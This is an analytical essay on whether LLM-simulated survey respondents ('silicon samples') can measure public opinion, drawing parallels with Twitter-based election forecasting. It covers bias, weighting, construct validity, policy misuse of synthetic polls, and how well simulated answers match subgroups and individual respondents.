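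Developers have replaced all of those models, but coverage is still uneven. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* reports that models match opinion well in only a few countries. Unlike Durmus and colleagues, it found that asking in a country's own language improved the match. In *Vox Populi, Vox AI?*, von der Heyde, Haensch and Wenz (2025) had GPT-3.5 predict the votes of respondents to a 2017 German election study. The predictions leaned towards the Greens and the Left, and were most accurate for typical voters such as committed partisans.

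Lack of text cannot be the whole explanation. Pew's digital twins represented Republicans badly, yet Republicans are close to half of American voters, and the internet contains plenty of text by and about them. Later training may have pulled the answers away from their views, or their views may have changed since the developers collected the text. Outsiders can rarely tell which, because companies publish little about either the initial or the later training.

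### Why a bigger silicon sample is no better

Meng's identity cannot be applied to a silicon sample by substituting the number of synthetic respondents for the number of people in the data. In the identity, everyone in the data is a member of the population, and Meng states as a condition that their recorded answers can be trusted. A silicon sample of any size contains no members of the population, and the accuracy of its answers is in doubt. Treating the people who wrote the training text as the sample does not work either, because a model does not average their opinions.

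Adding synthetic respondents, like averaging over more prompts, reduces random error but not the model's bias, *b*. With *k* respondents and an evenly split question, the typical error is about √(*b*² + 2500/*k*) percentage points. If the bias is 5 points, the typical error is 5.5 points with 500 respondents, 5.05 with 5,000 and 5.00 with a million. In practice, Verasight found that increasing the number of simulated voters from 500 to 5,000 barely changed the error.

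A tweet count becomes more accurate as it approaches a complete record of the electorate, but adding simulated respondents to a silicon sample does not bring it closer to such a record. A researcher could simulate all 130 million voters and still be off by 5 percentage points, the typical error of a random sample of 100 people.

### Can personas and weights repair the skew?

Defenders of silicon sampling can fairly answer much of this by pointing out that the researcher chooses the personas. A silicon sample can therefore include elderly widows in the same proportion as the census, and poststratification can correct any remaining imbalance. It doesn't matter if elderly widows wrote only a tiny part of the training text, as long as it was enough for the model to answer as they would.

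Poststratification corrects the size of each group but not the model's errors within a group. Suppose 30% of a population is over 60, and 40% of this group and 60% of younger people support a policy, so overall support is 54%. If a model gets the younger group right but estimates 55% support in the older group, the silicon sample will show 58.5% support overall, even with perfect weights.

The most thorough attempt at a repair starts from real people. In 2020, Cerina and Duch collected about 3 million tweets mentioning Trump or Biden from almost half a million users. They had GPT-3.5 read a user's profile and recent tweets and fill in a questionnaire on that person's behalf, covering age, sex, income, education, past vote and current vote. They chose this over asking a model to invent voters because, they argued, nobody understands how a model generates its answers well enough to trust an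 invented sample, and a poll has to pick up changes of opinion as they happen.

They then used multilevel regression and poststratification, which pollsters also use. The researcher divides the population into small cells, such as Black men in Alabama aged 55 to 64 with a certain income and past vote (Cerina and Duch had 117,844 cells). A statistical model estimates how each cell will vote, relying on similar cells where it has little or no data. The researcher then weights each estimate by the cell's true size and adds them up. One party's supporters may be underrepresented on Twitter in every cell, so Cerina and Duch added a correction based on each party's national support.

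In a revised version of the paper, Cerina and Duch (2025) compare the resulting estimates of Trump's lead or deficit in each state with the 2020 results.

| Source of the estimate | Users | RMSE (points) | Results inside the 90% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, 10 tweets per user | about 4,500 | 6 | 65% |
| GPT-3.5, 5 or more tweets per user | about 30,000 | 10 | 14% |
| Human readers, 10 tweets per user | about 4,300 | 11 | 47% |
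| FiveThirtyEight, a poll-based forecast | none | 5 | 88% |

An error of 6 points on the margin is impressive for data this skewed, and close to what FiveThirtyEight achieved with polls. The sample with almost seven times as many users did much worse. This may be because it had less text about each user, but the extra users did not make up for that. They mainly narrowed the intervals around wrong estimates, so only 14% of the results fell inside them. Even after the correction, the estimates favoured the Democrats, by 5 points in the smaller sample and 9 in the larger.

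The correction also needs to know how popular each party really is. In simulations, skewed samples produced 8.4 points more error than random samples, and the correction reduced that gap to 2.8 points. For the real election, Cerina and Duch took national support from FiveThirtyEight's polling averages. Their method can therefore spread a national polling figure across the states, where good polls are scarcer, but it can't replace the national polls. An earlier Dutch study also relied on polls, using them to correct the political leaning of its tweets. By Gayo-Avello's calculation, its corrected forecast, which also scored the tweets' tone, was less accurate than a plain count of tweets.

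It is also unclear whether GPT-3.5 worked out the users' votes from their tweets, because its training data ran to September 2021, ten months after the election. Cerina and Duch suggest that it may have produced labels that fitted a result it had already seen, which could explain why it outperformed human readers of the same accounts. Some of its other labels also look doubtful. Cerina and Duch report that, out of 1,000 users, GPT-3.5 would place about 590 more in households earning over $100,000 than a human reader would. Nobody knows these users' true incomes, but if the labels are wrong, the weights are applied to the wrong people.

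*PoSSUM* (Cerina, 2025) avoided the problem of the known result by running five polls of X users during the 2024 campaign with a version of GPT-4o whose training had ended in October 2023. The design dealt with each kind of selection. To reach people who seldom discuss politics, it devoted half of the search effort to trending topics of any kind. To keep the heaviest posters from dominating the sample, it limited how often the poll could include the same user. To adjust for who uses X at all, it applied quotas, followed by the same kind of regression and poststratification.

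The final poll, based on just over 1,000 users, predicted the winner correctly in 50 of 51 contests (the states and the District of Columbia), missing only Nevada. The RMSE on the margin was 7.3 points overall and about 3 points in the seven competitive states. Most of the overall error came from lopsided states, whose estimates the statistical model had pulled towards the average. The 90% intervals contained only 61% of the results. On average the estimates understated Trump's margin by 2.6 points, although many people think X users lean right.

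Much of this success came from past votes, which Cerina included in the quotas and in the regression. Most Americans vote for the same party from one election to the next, so a method that starts with the right number of former Trump and Biden voters in each state already comes close to the result. Weighting works well in cases like this, where the traits available for weighting explain most of the differences in opinion.

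Quotas and weights fail when opinion shifts inside a group and the data do not capture the shift. Cerina traces the poll's errors in Arizona and Nevada to Hispanic voters, whose move towards the Republicans it missed. Having the right number of Hispanic users did not help, because the answers assigned to them were wrong. The poll did have recent tweets from real people to draw on. An ordinary silicon sample has the quotas and weights but no tweets, so its Hispanic personas would vote according to patterns the model had learned before the campaign began.

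## Whether the quantity measured is public opinion

Even if a forecaster could read the tweets of a perfectly representative sample of voters, a forecast based on tweet counts would still rest on the assumption that people who name a party intend to vote for it. Construct validity is the extent to which a measure captures what it is meant to measure, and it is a concern for simulated answers as well as for tweets.

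In *Digital Trace Data in the Study of Public Opinion*, Jungherr, Schoen and colleagues (2017) describe how social scientists normally establish that a measure captures the intended concept (construct validity). Researchers start with a reason to expect the measure to follow the concept, then check that it agrees with accepted measures of the concept (convergent validity) and is not tracking something else (discriminant validity). Nearly all the studies that claimed success with Twitter had checked only for agreement with votes or polls. A count that measured public attention rather than support would pass that check in any election where the most talked-about party was also the most popular.

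### Attention and support

Jungherr and colleagues tested the two interpretations on Germany's federal election of 22 September 2013. They collected about 1.4 million political tweets from the twelve weeks before it and counted mentions of eight parties. They also tried to identify favourable tweets in three ways. Human readers judged a sample of about 6,500, a statistical program estimated tone, and the team counted tweets that used the German convention of adding a plus sign to a party's name, as in #cdu+.

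| Source of the estimate | MAE (points) |
|---|---|
| Opinion polls | 1.1 |
| Share of tweets naming the party | 7.4 |
| Share of tweets with the party's hashtag | 9.7 |
| Share of favourable tweets, judged by human readers | 13.1 |
| Share of favourable tweets, judged by a program | 14.8 |
| Share of plus-sign hashtags | 16.8 |

Selecting only the favourable tweets made the forecast worse, even when people did the selecting. The Pirates and the AfD, a new party critical of the euro, together won 6.9% of the vote but received 78% of the plus signs that marked tweets as favourable.

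Selection explains some of this, since both parties had unusually active supporters online, but it does not explain the timing of the tweets. On 15 September the liberal FDP failed to win seats in Bavaria's state election. Mentions of the party jumped that day and stayed high for the final week, with many people writing about the FDP because it was losing and speculating that it would drop out of the federal parliament too. Its share of tweets over the twelve weeks implied almost 17% of the vote, but it won 4.8% and did drop out.

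Changes in the parties' shares of tweets over time also did not match changes in their poll standing. On the trend lines that Jungherr and colleagues fitted, the Greens fell from about 14.5% to 10% in the polls while their share of tweets rose from about 5% to 7%. For every party, the same-day correlation between poll standing and share of tweets was between −0.11 and 0.20.

In one American election, tweets about the result made a count of mentions look like a successful forecast. For *How (Not) To Predict Elections*, Metaxas, Mustafaraj and Gayo-Avello collected tweets about the January 2010 special Senate election in Massachusetts, in which the Republican Scott Brown beat the Democrat Martha Coakley. Brown received 53.3% of the mentions and 52.4% of the two-party vote, but the collection ran until the day after the election. Coakley led in mentions by 54% to 46% in the six days before the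 vote. In the ten hours after it, Brown received 70% of the mentions because people were discussing his win.

Attention and support sometimes go together. Jungherr and colleagues studied a single, uneventful campaign in a country where few people used Twitter, and they expect tweet counts to predict results better where the same parties dominate both online and in the vote. A forecaster would need to know beforehand that an election met this condition, and forecasters usually learn which parties are popular from polls.

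### Scoring the tone of political tweets

Sentiment analysis was supposed to separate support from mere attention. Metaxas and colleagues used a simple version on the Massachusetts tweets. A program subtracted the number of negative words in each tweet from the number of positive ones. They counted a favourable tweet about one candidate as support for that candidate, and an unfavourable one as support for the opponent.

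They then checked the program against their own reading of 2,259 tweets, each by a different user in Massachusetts. They sorted the tweets into five categories: for Brown, against Brown, for Coakley, against Coakley, and neutral. The program's accuracy, averaged over the five categories, was 36.85%, compared with 33.3% for guessing among its three labels (positive, negative and neutral). It did worst on the 592 tweets that opposed a candidate, scoring 194 as positive and only 143 as negative.

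The team also had 925 tweets from an organised smear campaign against Coakley. The program scored 369 as positive, 212 as neutral and 344 as negative, so it missed the hostility in 63% of them. A word list cannot detect sarcasm or insinuation, and propagandists can choose words that it misclassifies.

In a last check, Metaxas and colleagues estimated the politics of some 14,000 users from the members of Congress they followed. These estimates correlated in the expected direction with the preferences the program inferred from the users' tweets, but the correlation was only 0.18.

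With this program, the forecast for Massachusetts was off by 1.1 points. The same method gave the Democrat in Delaware 38.8% of the two-party vote, but he won 58.6%. One accurate total is therefore poor evidence that a method measures opinion, and the same is true of a silicon sample that matches one poll.

In *From Tweets to Polls*, O'Connor, Balasubramanyan and colleagues (2010) hoped that such errors would cancel out, but warned in a footnote that errors related to opinion would be a problem. Gayo-Avello found that, for 2008, 88.8% of the users the program classed as Obama voters were classed correctly, but only 17.7% of those it classed as McCain voters were. At those rates, the mistakes in the two directions cancel only if the program classes about 88% of users as Obama voters.

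Those percentages also show that the labels were little better than random. If 85% of a group support Obama and a program labels people at random, it will be correct for about 85% of the people it labels as Obama voters and 15% of those it labels as McCain voters. Gayo-Avello's two percentages add up to 106.5, compared with about 100 for random labels, whatever the true split.

The German result suggests that replacing the word list with a current language model would not have been enough to produce an accurate forecast, although the model would interpret these tweets far better. Human readers understood the tweets, and the forecast based on their judgements still missed by 13 points.

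### When tone followed the polls

The best evidence that tweets can track opinion also comes from O'Connor and colleagues. They had a billion tweets from 2008 and 2009. For each day they took the tweets containing a chosen word, divided the number with a positive term by the number with a negative term, and averaged the ratio over 15 days.

For tweets containing "jobs", this ratio had a correlation of 0.73 with Gallup's daily poll of confidence in the economy. For tweets containing "Obama", the correlation was also 0.73 with his approval rating in 2009, but −0.08 with his support in the 2008 election polls.

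The successes are weaker than they look. The correlation with economic confidence fell to 0.10 when the team replaced "jobs" with "job" and to 0.07 with "economy", and the theory doesn't explain why only "jobs" should work. Obama's approval declined steadily during 2009, so any other steadily declining series would have correlated with it. His standing in the 2008 polls correlated with the number of tweets naming him (0.79), but also with the number naming his opponent, McCain (0.74). O'Connor and colleagues suggest that both counts reflected the amount of election news, most of which was good for Obama.

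Forecasts of Gallup's confidence figure a month ahead had a correlation with the outcome of 0.775 when made from tweets and 0.804 when made from the poll's own earlier values. Using both raised the correlation only to 0.810. The tweets predicted the poll badly until the middle of 2009, and then they began to work. Twitter's traffic grew fiftyfold between early 2008 and late 2009, so the people writing at the end of that period may have been quite different from those writing at the start.

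In 2016 Cody, Reagan and colleagues reported in *Public opinion polling with Twitter* that the sentiment of tweets correlated well with several traditional survey measures. They describe their approach as analogous to that of O'Connor's team, but they scored words by a different method, so their result supports the general idea without showing that the original measure kept working after 2009. Jungherr and colleagues, who looked at party support in 2013, found no such relationship.

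### Measuring opinion and predicting a poll

Synthetic respondents avoid one of Twitter's problems because a language model can answer the pollster's exact question. Jungherr and colleagues point out that a survey question makes people stop and evaluate a politician, while people tweet in reaction to the news or to one another.

The objection to silicon samples is that nobody in the population has answered the questions. Silver Bulletin argues that a silicon sample only predicts a poll, without collecting data as a poll does. This distinction has a practical consequence.

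Suppose a population is divided into groups, where group *g* makes up a fraction *w*<sub>g</sub> of the population and a percentage *y*<sub>g</sub> of that group supports some policy. Overall support is the sum of *w*<sub>g</sub> × *y*<sub>g</sub> over all the groups. A pollster and a silicon sampler can take the same *w*<sub>g</sub> from the census, but the pollster gets *y*<sub>g</sub> from people interviewed this week, while the silicon sampler gets it from a language model. If support falls by 10 points in a group that makes up 20% of the population, the poll's expected result falls by 2 points, provided the people who answer resemble the rest of their group. The silicon sample's result stays the same unless somebody gives the model information from which it can infer the change.

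A prediction can still be more accurate than a measurement. A random sample of 100 people has a typical error of 5 points, so a model with a typical error of 4 points would be more accurate. A table of average July temperatures may be closer to the truth than a bad thermometer, although the table can't show a heatwave.

Defenders of simulation reply that polls rely on models too. Pollsters decide how to weight their samples and whom to count as a likely voter, and Silver Bulletin concedes that these decisions can change published results dramatically. Polls that use multilevel regression and poststratification to estimate opinion in small districts, for example, depend more on modelling than on local interviews.

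The reply is correct, and it means that in some cases polls and simulations differ by degree. A useful test is whether the result would change if people changed their minds and nothing else happened. A weighted poll passes this test, while an ordinary silicon sample fails it. Cerina's 2024 polls of X users pass in part, because a language model filled in the answers but based them on what real people had recently written. Silver Bulletin is consistent, since it also excludes polls made by multilevel regression and poststratification from its averages.

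Ben Warner of Electric Twin accepts the distinction. He told Silver Bulletin that polling and simulation are different tools, and that he would probably not expect other data to beat asking people how they will vote. Rossi, Harrison and Shklovski argue in *The Problems of LLM-generated Data in Social Science Research* that data from language models rest on fundamentally different assumptions about knowledge than older kinds of synthetic data do.

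If a silicon sample does not measure opinion, it may measure something related to it, as tweet counts measured attention. It may measure a group's reputation, such as what people write about Republicans or pensioners rather than what Republicans or pensioners think. Natalie Jackson, a pollster, gave Silver Bulletin the example of voters in Arizona and Nevada who in 2024 chose Trump and also voted to expand abortion rights. A model that follows the reputation of Trump voters will produce too few who support abortion rights. A silicon sample may also reflect the politeness that developers train into their models. John Hagner, a Democratic pollster, had heard reports that simulated respondents could not be made as racist, sexist or negative as human ones.

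Researchers could test directly whether a silicon sample reproduces a group's reputation instead of its opinions. They could ask Republicans for their own opinions and ask a separate sample of the public to guess what Republicans think. If the simulated Republicans matched the guesses better than the opinions, the silicon sample would lack discriminant validity, even if it performed well on average.

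### Old attitudes, fresh news and new questions

Collecting new data matters least for a stable attitude that pollsters have measured many times, such as trust in doctors. What people said three years ago is then a good guide to what they would say now, and it is probably in a model's training data. Silver Bulletin accepts that some techniques can reproduce common toplines. But a simulation cannot establish that an attitude has stayed stable, so somebody still has to ask people, if less often.

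Opinions that last week's news may have changed are harder to simulate. Companies can supply the news, as Aaru does by giving its simulated people the kinds of articles they would be likely to read. But the model must still predict how people will react, which is usually what the client wants to find out. Ipsos' *Marginal Moments* describes an experiment with AI personas during a British general election campaign. Summaries of the televised debates had little effect on how the personas would vote. But after reading statements by local candidates, four in five personas preferred a candidate from a party they had not previously favoured. It is hard to believe that such statements sway so many real voters. Ipsos says that its personas cannot fully replicate human decisions and are most useful for early creative work.

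Nate Silver, who edits Silver Bulletin, argues that cheap inference makes original data more valuable. A model may give a reasonable estimate for a group that pollsters struggle to reach, such as young Black men who voted for Trump. If that group's views shift, only a campaign that has talked to those voters will notice. Hispanic voters shifted in this way in 2024, and Cerina's poll missed it.

When no poll has asked a question before, the model has no earlier result to repeat. An essay published by Harvard's Ash Center describes answering such questions as the method's great strength, because a model can generalise to new subjects and will often anticipate the answers at least as well as a human political expert. It adds that this accuracy is "not guaranteed". Such a prediction is useful to someone who would otherwise have asked an expert, but it is not a survey result.

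Polls also have trouble with new questions, because many people have no settled view of an obscure proposal and make up an answer on the spot. The poll then partly creates the opinion it reports. But human respondents can say they don't know, as 29% did when Morris asked about zoning. A politician can infer from this that the public has not made up its mind and might be open to persuasion. A simulation that leaves out the undecided makes opinion look firmer than it is. If the decision is important, a researcher can ask a few hundred people the new question and compare their answers with the simulated ones.

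### Simulated opinion in policy debates

In March 2026 Heartland Forward, an organisation based in Arkansas, published what it called a poll on maternal health, produced by Aaru. *Maternal Health Poll* (2026) reports that 88% of Americans see maternal mortality as a serious problem and 78.8% support more federal funding to reduce it. According to a note at the end, Aaru simulates thousands of individuals built from demographic and behavioural data, and this approach, unlike traditional polling, is not subject to bias. The claim about bias is false, given the evidence that models represent some groups much better than others.

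Most of the results concern opinions, but one concerns events in people's lives. Nearly 60% of "respondents", and 67.7% of rural ones, reported that they or someone close to them had experienced complications in pregnancy or childbirth. The document concludes that the crisis affects rural communities more directly. Because the respondents are simulated, the figures are a model's estimates of a health statistic, though they are worded as testimony. They may be near the truth, but a health department that used them to decide where to place clinics would be relying on experiences that nobody had reported.

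Axios used this simulation to report that a majority of people trust their doctors and nurses, without mentioning that the people were simulated. In the published results, 52.6% trust physicians and 52.1% trust nurses, so an error of 3 points could remove either majority. The polling site 50+1, which declined to include synthetic polls in its collection, noted that the Axios report looked like a report on any other poll. In its own announcement, Heartland Forward (2026) wrote that "Americans are united on maternal health" and presented the research alongside a plan for states to halve maternal mortality within five years. On the same day, Axios published *Olivia Walton* (2026), an interview in which Walton, the founder of Heartland Forward's maternal health centre, called on states and employers to take the lead.

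Better maternal care may well be popular, and a human survey might have found similar support. But legislators give weight to the claim that the public wants something because members of the public have said so, and in this case they had not. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026), which proposes a way to improve simulated surveys, lists presenting synthetic opinion as real among the possible misuses and warns against substituting simulated samples for surveys of people.

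Mixing real and simulated respondents makes the problem harder to see. Around the same time, the Public Sentiment Institute added 114 AI agents to an online sample of 373 people. Warner told Silver Bulletin that he did not find this very defensible. The agents made up 23% of the total, so if their answers were wrong by 10 points, they would move the combined result by 2.3 points. Applying the usual margin-of-error formula to all 487 would also reduce the margin from 5.1 points to 4.4, although the pollster had still questioned only 373 people.

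Governments have an interest in cheap ways to try out policies. *Fake Plastic Voters* (Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 report by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre as showing that agents driven by language models can serve as believable stand-ins for people in simulated environments. The report is research into the technique, not an example of a government using it to decide policy. Believability is also a low standard, since the smear against Coakley and the forecast of a Pirate victory both involved plenty of realistic text.

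### When a party may use simulated voters

Political campaigns took an early interest in synthetic respondents. Marginal Revolution's *Using AI in politics* (2023) quotes a strategist who had tried simulated polls and focus groups the year before. The strategist found the responses of synthetic swing voters indistinguishable from those of real people. A focus group is a discussion, usually among six to ten people, that a party convenes to hear how voters talk about an issue. Real groups have well-known faults. One loud person can dominate, the sample is tiny, and organising several takes weeks.

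Novelli and colleagues propose rules for when a party may use a simulated group instead of real people, based first on the party's purpose. A party that wants to discover how voters form and defend their views needs real people, because the evidence is in how they interrupt, fall silent or change their minds. Simulated participants tend to agree too readily, drift from their assigned personas and leave out minority opinions. Simulation can help if the party only wants to compare a few messages, within limits that depend on how serious a mistake would be.

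| Purpose | Cost of a mistake | What the party should use |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing messages | Low: internal brainstorming | Invented personas, or personas built from data on voters |
| Comparing messages | Moderate: reversible choices, such as scheduling | Personas built from data, with a check against real people |
| Comparing messages | High: paid advertising or the targeting of voters | Simulation checked against people, then human groups or experiments before anything goes out |
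| Understanding how voters form their views | Any | A human focus group, with AI only assisting |

Novelli told Karpas (2026), in *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, that whether to enter an alliance with another party is too risky a decision to base on simulated voters. According to the paper, simulations calibrated to past elections may also be useful approximations while politics is stable, but the party should go back to live groups in volatile periods, such as after a scandal or a change of leader.

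The distinction between comparing messages and understanding voters is sensible, because some errors disappear in a comparison. A model that overstates the appeal of every message by 8 points will still rank them correctly. But the error may differ between messages, and a model that is too agreeable could rank a conciliatory slogan above an angry one that works better on real voters. The rules come from known weaknesses of the technique, and a party that adopted them would still need to check whether its simulations rank messages as voters do.

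Novelli and colleagues raise two further problems that greater accuracy would not solve. Because simulations are cheap, party factions could keep commissioning them until one supports their position. And a party that always chooses a simulation, which is ready in hours, may lose the staff who know how to interpret a real conversation. The researchers concede that the second problem is less serious for parties that could never afford focus groups, for which a simulation might be better than nothing.

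### Accuracy and having a say

Most objections to simulated opinion are about accuracy and could in principle be met with better models, but one would apply even to a perfect simulation. Suppose a town council wants to close a library and a simulation correctly predicts that 60% of residents are opposed. The council now knows what it would have learned from a survey, but no resident has had the chance to object, propose an alternative or learn that the neighbours feel the same way, and no one can later hold the council to an answer residents gave it. If the purpose of consulting people is to give them a part in the decision, correctly predicting their views does not achieve it.

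Jackson's main reason for keeping simulation out of politics is that pollsters, as she told Silver Bulletin, are trying to represent the voice of the people. A probability sample gives every resident a chance of being asked, and those who are asked can answer in ways that surprise the people in charge. This holds even though a national survey of 1,000 leaves out almost everyone and its respondents have no power over what happens next. Those limits are a fair argument against treating any poll as a form of participation.

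The participation objection is therefore strongest for public consultations, hearings and citizens' assemblies, where taking part is much of the purpose. It is weaker for surveys, and hardly applies to a campaign that wants to discard the worst three of ten slogans before showing the rest to voters. The accuracy objection applies in all these cases, though a mistake about slogans does less harm.

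Jennifer Stromer-Galley, who studies political campaigns at Syracuse University, told Karpas about a danger that involves both objections. Politicians help decide what the public thinks about. She fears that if they learn about public opinion from AI and repeat it to the public, the shared picture of what people believe will be based on something artificial. People who hear that the country is united may become less willing to disagree in public. Later polls could then move towards the simulation's results and make it appear to have been right.

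## Matching averages and matching people

The Twitter studies compared each party's share of all tweets with its share of the vote. Many of the successes reported for silicon samples also come from comparing totals. But people who pay for a survey usually also want to know what separate groups think and which opinions go together, and a silicon sample can be wrong about both even when its totals are right.

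### Four levels of agreement

Simulated answers can agree with human ones at four levels, from lowest to highest. The first is the topline, the overall percentage giving each answer. The second is subgroup estimates, such as the percentage of Republicans who give a particular answer. The third is relations between answers, such as whether people who want lower taxes also want higher pensions. The fourth is the whole respondent, the complete set of answers one person gives.

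Two populations can have the same toplines and still differ at the higher levels. In both of these invented populations, half the people want a tax cut and half want higher pensions.

| | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| Want both | 40% | 10% |
| Want only the tax cut | 10% | 40% |
| Want only higher pensions | 10% | 40% |
| Want neither | 40% | 10% |
| Total for the tax cut | 50% | 50% |
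| Total for higher pensions | 50% | 50% |

A party that promises both measures pleases 40% of people in population A and 10% in population B. If A were the real public and B the silicon sample, their toplines would match perfectly.

Matching every pair of answers isn't enough either. Suppose a third yes-or-no question also splits people evenly. In one population, all eight combinations of answers are equally common. In another, everyone says yes to exactly two questions or to none, and those four combinations are equally common. In both populations, every topline is 50%, and knowing one answer doesn't help predict another. But an eighth of the first population says yes to all three questions, and nobody in the second does.

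### The original claim

Argyle and colleagues set the standard that later work has tried to meet. They called it algorithmic fidelity, which is how closely a model's answers, conditioned on personas, reproduce the patterns in human answers. They proposed four criteria. Readers should be unable to tell the model's answers from human ones, and should be able to infer the persona's traits from the answers. The answers should follow naturally from the persona in content and tone. The fourth criterion, which they called pattern correspondence, is that the relations among ideas, demographic traits and behaviour should match those in human data.

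A stereotype can satisfy most of these criteria. A simulated Republican who gives the typical Republican answer to every question sounds natural and is easy to identify as a Republican. Real people are harder to identify because many hold some views that are unusual for their group. Only pattern correspondence requires traits and opinions to relate to one another as they do in a human sample.

The best-known test used the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey of American voters. Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3, a 2020 model, personas copied from people who took the survey between 2012 and 2020, and had it predict how each person voted. The predictions correlated with the actual votes at 0.90 to 0.94, according to *AI-generated survey data*, a set of notes on this literature.

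These are tetrachoric correlations, which estimate how closely two either/or variables would be related if each reflected an underlying continuous scale. They are higher than ordinary correlations. If two candidates are tied in both the predictions and the votes, a tetrachoric correlation *r* means that the predictions match a fraction 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π of the votes. A correlation of 0.90 therefore means that the model correctly predicts the votes of roughly 86% of people, and 0.94 means 89%.

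That result was striking for a model with no training for the task, but the personas included party and ideology, which are enough to guess most votes. The method failed for independents, whose votes are the hardest to guess.

### Close averages, wrong relations

Bisbee and colleagues (2024) used the same survey to study feelings instead of votes. They based personas on 7,530 people who took part in 2016 or 2020. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model then behind ChatGPT, rated 16 groups and parties, such as Muslims, immigrants and the Democratic Party, on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). They created 30 synthetic respondents for each real one and collected about 3.6 million ratings.

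The averages were good. The groups came out in largely the same order of popularity as in the human ratings, and every synthetic average fell within one standard deviation of the human one. One standard deviation is a lenient criterion, though, because people's ratings differ widely.

Within each party, the synthetic answers were too extreme. Synthetic Democrats liked liberals more and conservatives less than real Democrats did, and synthetic Republicans, especially Black Republicans, were too hostile to the other side. These errors were typically 10 to 20 points, but they were not visible when the team averaged across the parties.

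The synthetic ratings also varied too little, which can mislead anyone using them to plan a human survey. Bisbee and colleagues calculated how many partisans a survey would need to detect a change since 2012 in the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other. This number is proportional to (*σ*/*δ*)², where *δ* is the size of the change and *σ* is the standard deviation of the gap. The human data gave *δ* = 7.8 and *σ* = 31.4, while GPT-3.5 gave 12.5 and 16.1. The simulation implied that 33 people would be enough for a 99% chance of detecting the change, but the human data imply about 300. A real survey of 33 people would have less than a one-in-three chance of detecting it.

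Political scientists use such surveys mostly for regressions, which estimate how an answer changes with one trait, such as age, among people who are otherwise alike. Of the regression coefficients from the synthetic data, 48% differed significantly from the human ones, and 32% of those, or about 15% of all the coefficients, had the opposite sign. The synthetic data was most accurate on the effects of ideology. It overstated the effects of party and was far less accurate on most other traits.

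The results also changed over time. The same prompt gave similar ratings in April and June 2023, but in July, after OpenAI had updated the model, the coldest ratings rose and the warmest fell somewhat. Repeating the study that summer with the same personas would have made Americans appear less divided.

Bisbee and colleagues considered this an easy test, because the questions were about American politics and the surveys took place before the model's training ended. Their results were often worse for other questions and other countries.

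### What newer models do

Developers have long since replaced GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so these failures are weak evidence about current models. More recent tests find some of the same faults. A simulation by Morris and colleagues came within 2.1 points of a human poll on Donald Trump's approval and within 1.8 points on which party people would vote for in the congressional elections. On newer or less prominent questions, it missed by as much as 12.8 points. Using newer models, combining models and adding live news did not help, and some of these changes made the answers worse.

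Small errors in a synthetic survey's overall results can hide large errors for subgroups. According to Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report IV*, the overall results in the company's first study were within 4 points of the human figures on frequently asked political questions. The average error for subgroups was 10 points, and the error for the smallest subgroups could reach 30. Some of this may be sampling error in the human survey, since the margin of error for a subgroup of 50 people is about 14 points, but sampling error alone is unlikely to explain a 30-point difference.

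Smith and colleagues at Pew found errors in digital twins, especially for Republicans and Black adults. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026), the part of their study about accuracy, reports that the twins tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and to portray some answers as nearly universal. The twins' answers also changed with the AI model behind them, so a company that has validated its twins on one model cannot assume they will perform as well on the next.

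An error that makes an answer look nearly universal can mislead a client more than another error of the same size. If a simulation puts support for a policy at 97% when the real figure is 80%, it misses by 17 points and shrinks the opposition from one person in five to one in 33, so a legislator who relied on it would not expect an argument.

The relations between synthetic respondents' answers are also unreliable. In *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, Barrie and Cerina (2026) compared 28 language models with the 2024 General Social Survey, a large US survey of attitudes, on 52 questions. They found that the models' personas did not reproduce the structure of real people's beliefs. One of their measures was the share of variation in answers that a single dimension can explain, which would be high if everybody's opinions lined up neatly from left to right.

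### Looking for each person's nearest match

*Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (Kumagae and Kaneko, 2026) tests the highest level of agreement directly. It uses 100 questions from each of two surveys of Americans, the World Values Survey (2,594 respondents) and the 2024 ANES (5,453 respondents). It represents each person as a list of 100 answers and measures the distance between two people as the average difference between their answers.

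Kumagae and Kaneko's measure, the respondent coverage gap, is based on the distance from each human to the most similar synthetic respondent. They found the distance within which 95% of the humans had a synthetic match, and divided it by the distance within which 95% had a match among the other humans. If those distances were 0.25 and 0.20, the gap would be 1.25. A value of 1 means the synthetic sample covers the population as well as another human sample would. Separate groups of real respondents scored 1.00 on both surveys, as they should.

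Each comparison was within a demographic group, such as women in their thirties. Every model simulated 100 respondents per group. Each respondent answered one question at a time, with up to three of its earlier answers in view. The six models were GPT-5.4 nano, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma 4 12B, gpt-oss-20b and Llama 3.3 70B. Most are small or inexpensive, the kind a researcher might choose for thousands of interviews.

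Kumagae and Kaneko also built respondents without a language model. The simplest method drew each answer independently, based on how often real people in the same demographic group gave it. A more elaborate method, the Gaussian copula, also reproduced how pairs of answers were related.

| Source of respondents | World Values Survey | ANES |
|---|---|---|
| Another human sample | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gaussian copula | 1.04 | 1.09 |
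| Independent draws | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Six language models | 1.20 to 1.28 | 1.28 to 1.37 |
| The same models, corrected to human percentages | 1.13 to 1.15 | 1.18 to 1.23 |

All six models did worse than the independent draws, in which a person's answers are related only through their demographic group. But the independent draws had a large advantage because they used the correct human percentages for each question and group, which the models had to estimate. When Kumagae and Kaneko adjusted the models' answers to match those percentages, all six did better than the independent draws. The models had therefore learned something about which opinions go together, though less than the copula captured from the human data.

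A researcher can make independent draws or fit a copula only after questioning people from the group, so the comparison also doesn't offer a cheaper way to simulate a survey. Kumagae and Kaneko treat both methods as reference points rather than competitors.

Gemini Flash-Lite, Gemma and Llama produced respondents who were too similar to typical people, leaving unusual people without a match. On the ANES questions, the other three models had the opposite fault, producing some respondents who were unlike anyone in the human sample. Checking a simulation's toplines would not reveal either fault.

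Stronger models and better prompts helped somewhat, but no model matched the copula in any setting. Including all of a respondent's earlier answers, instead of at most three, reduced the gap for every model on both surveys. On the ANES, the larger GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly better than the independent draws.

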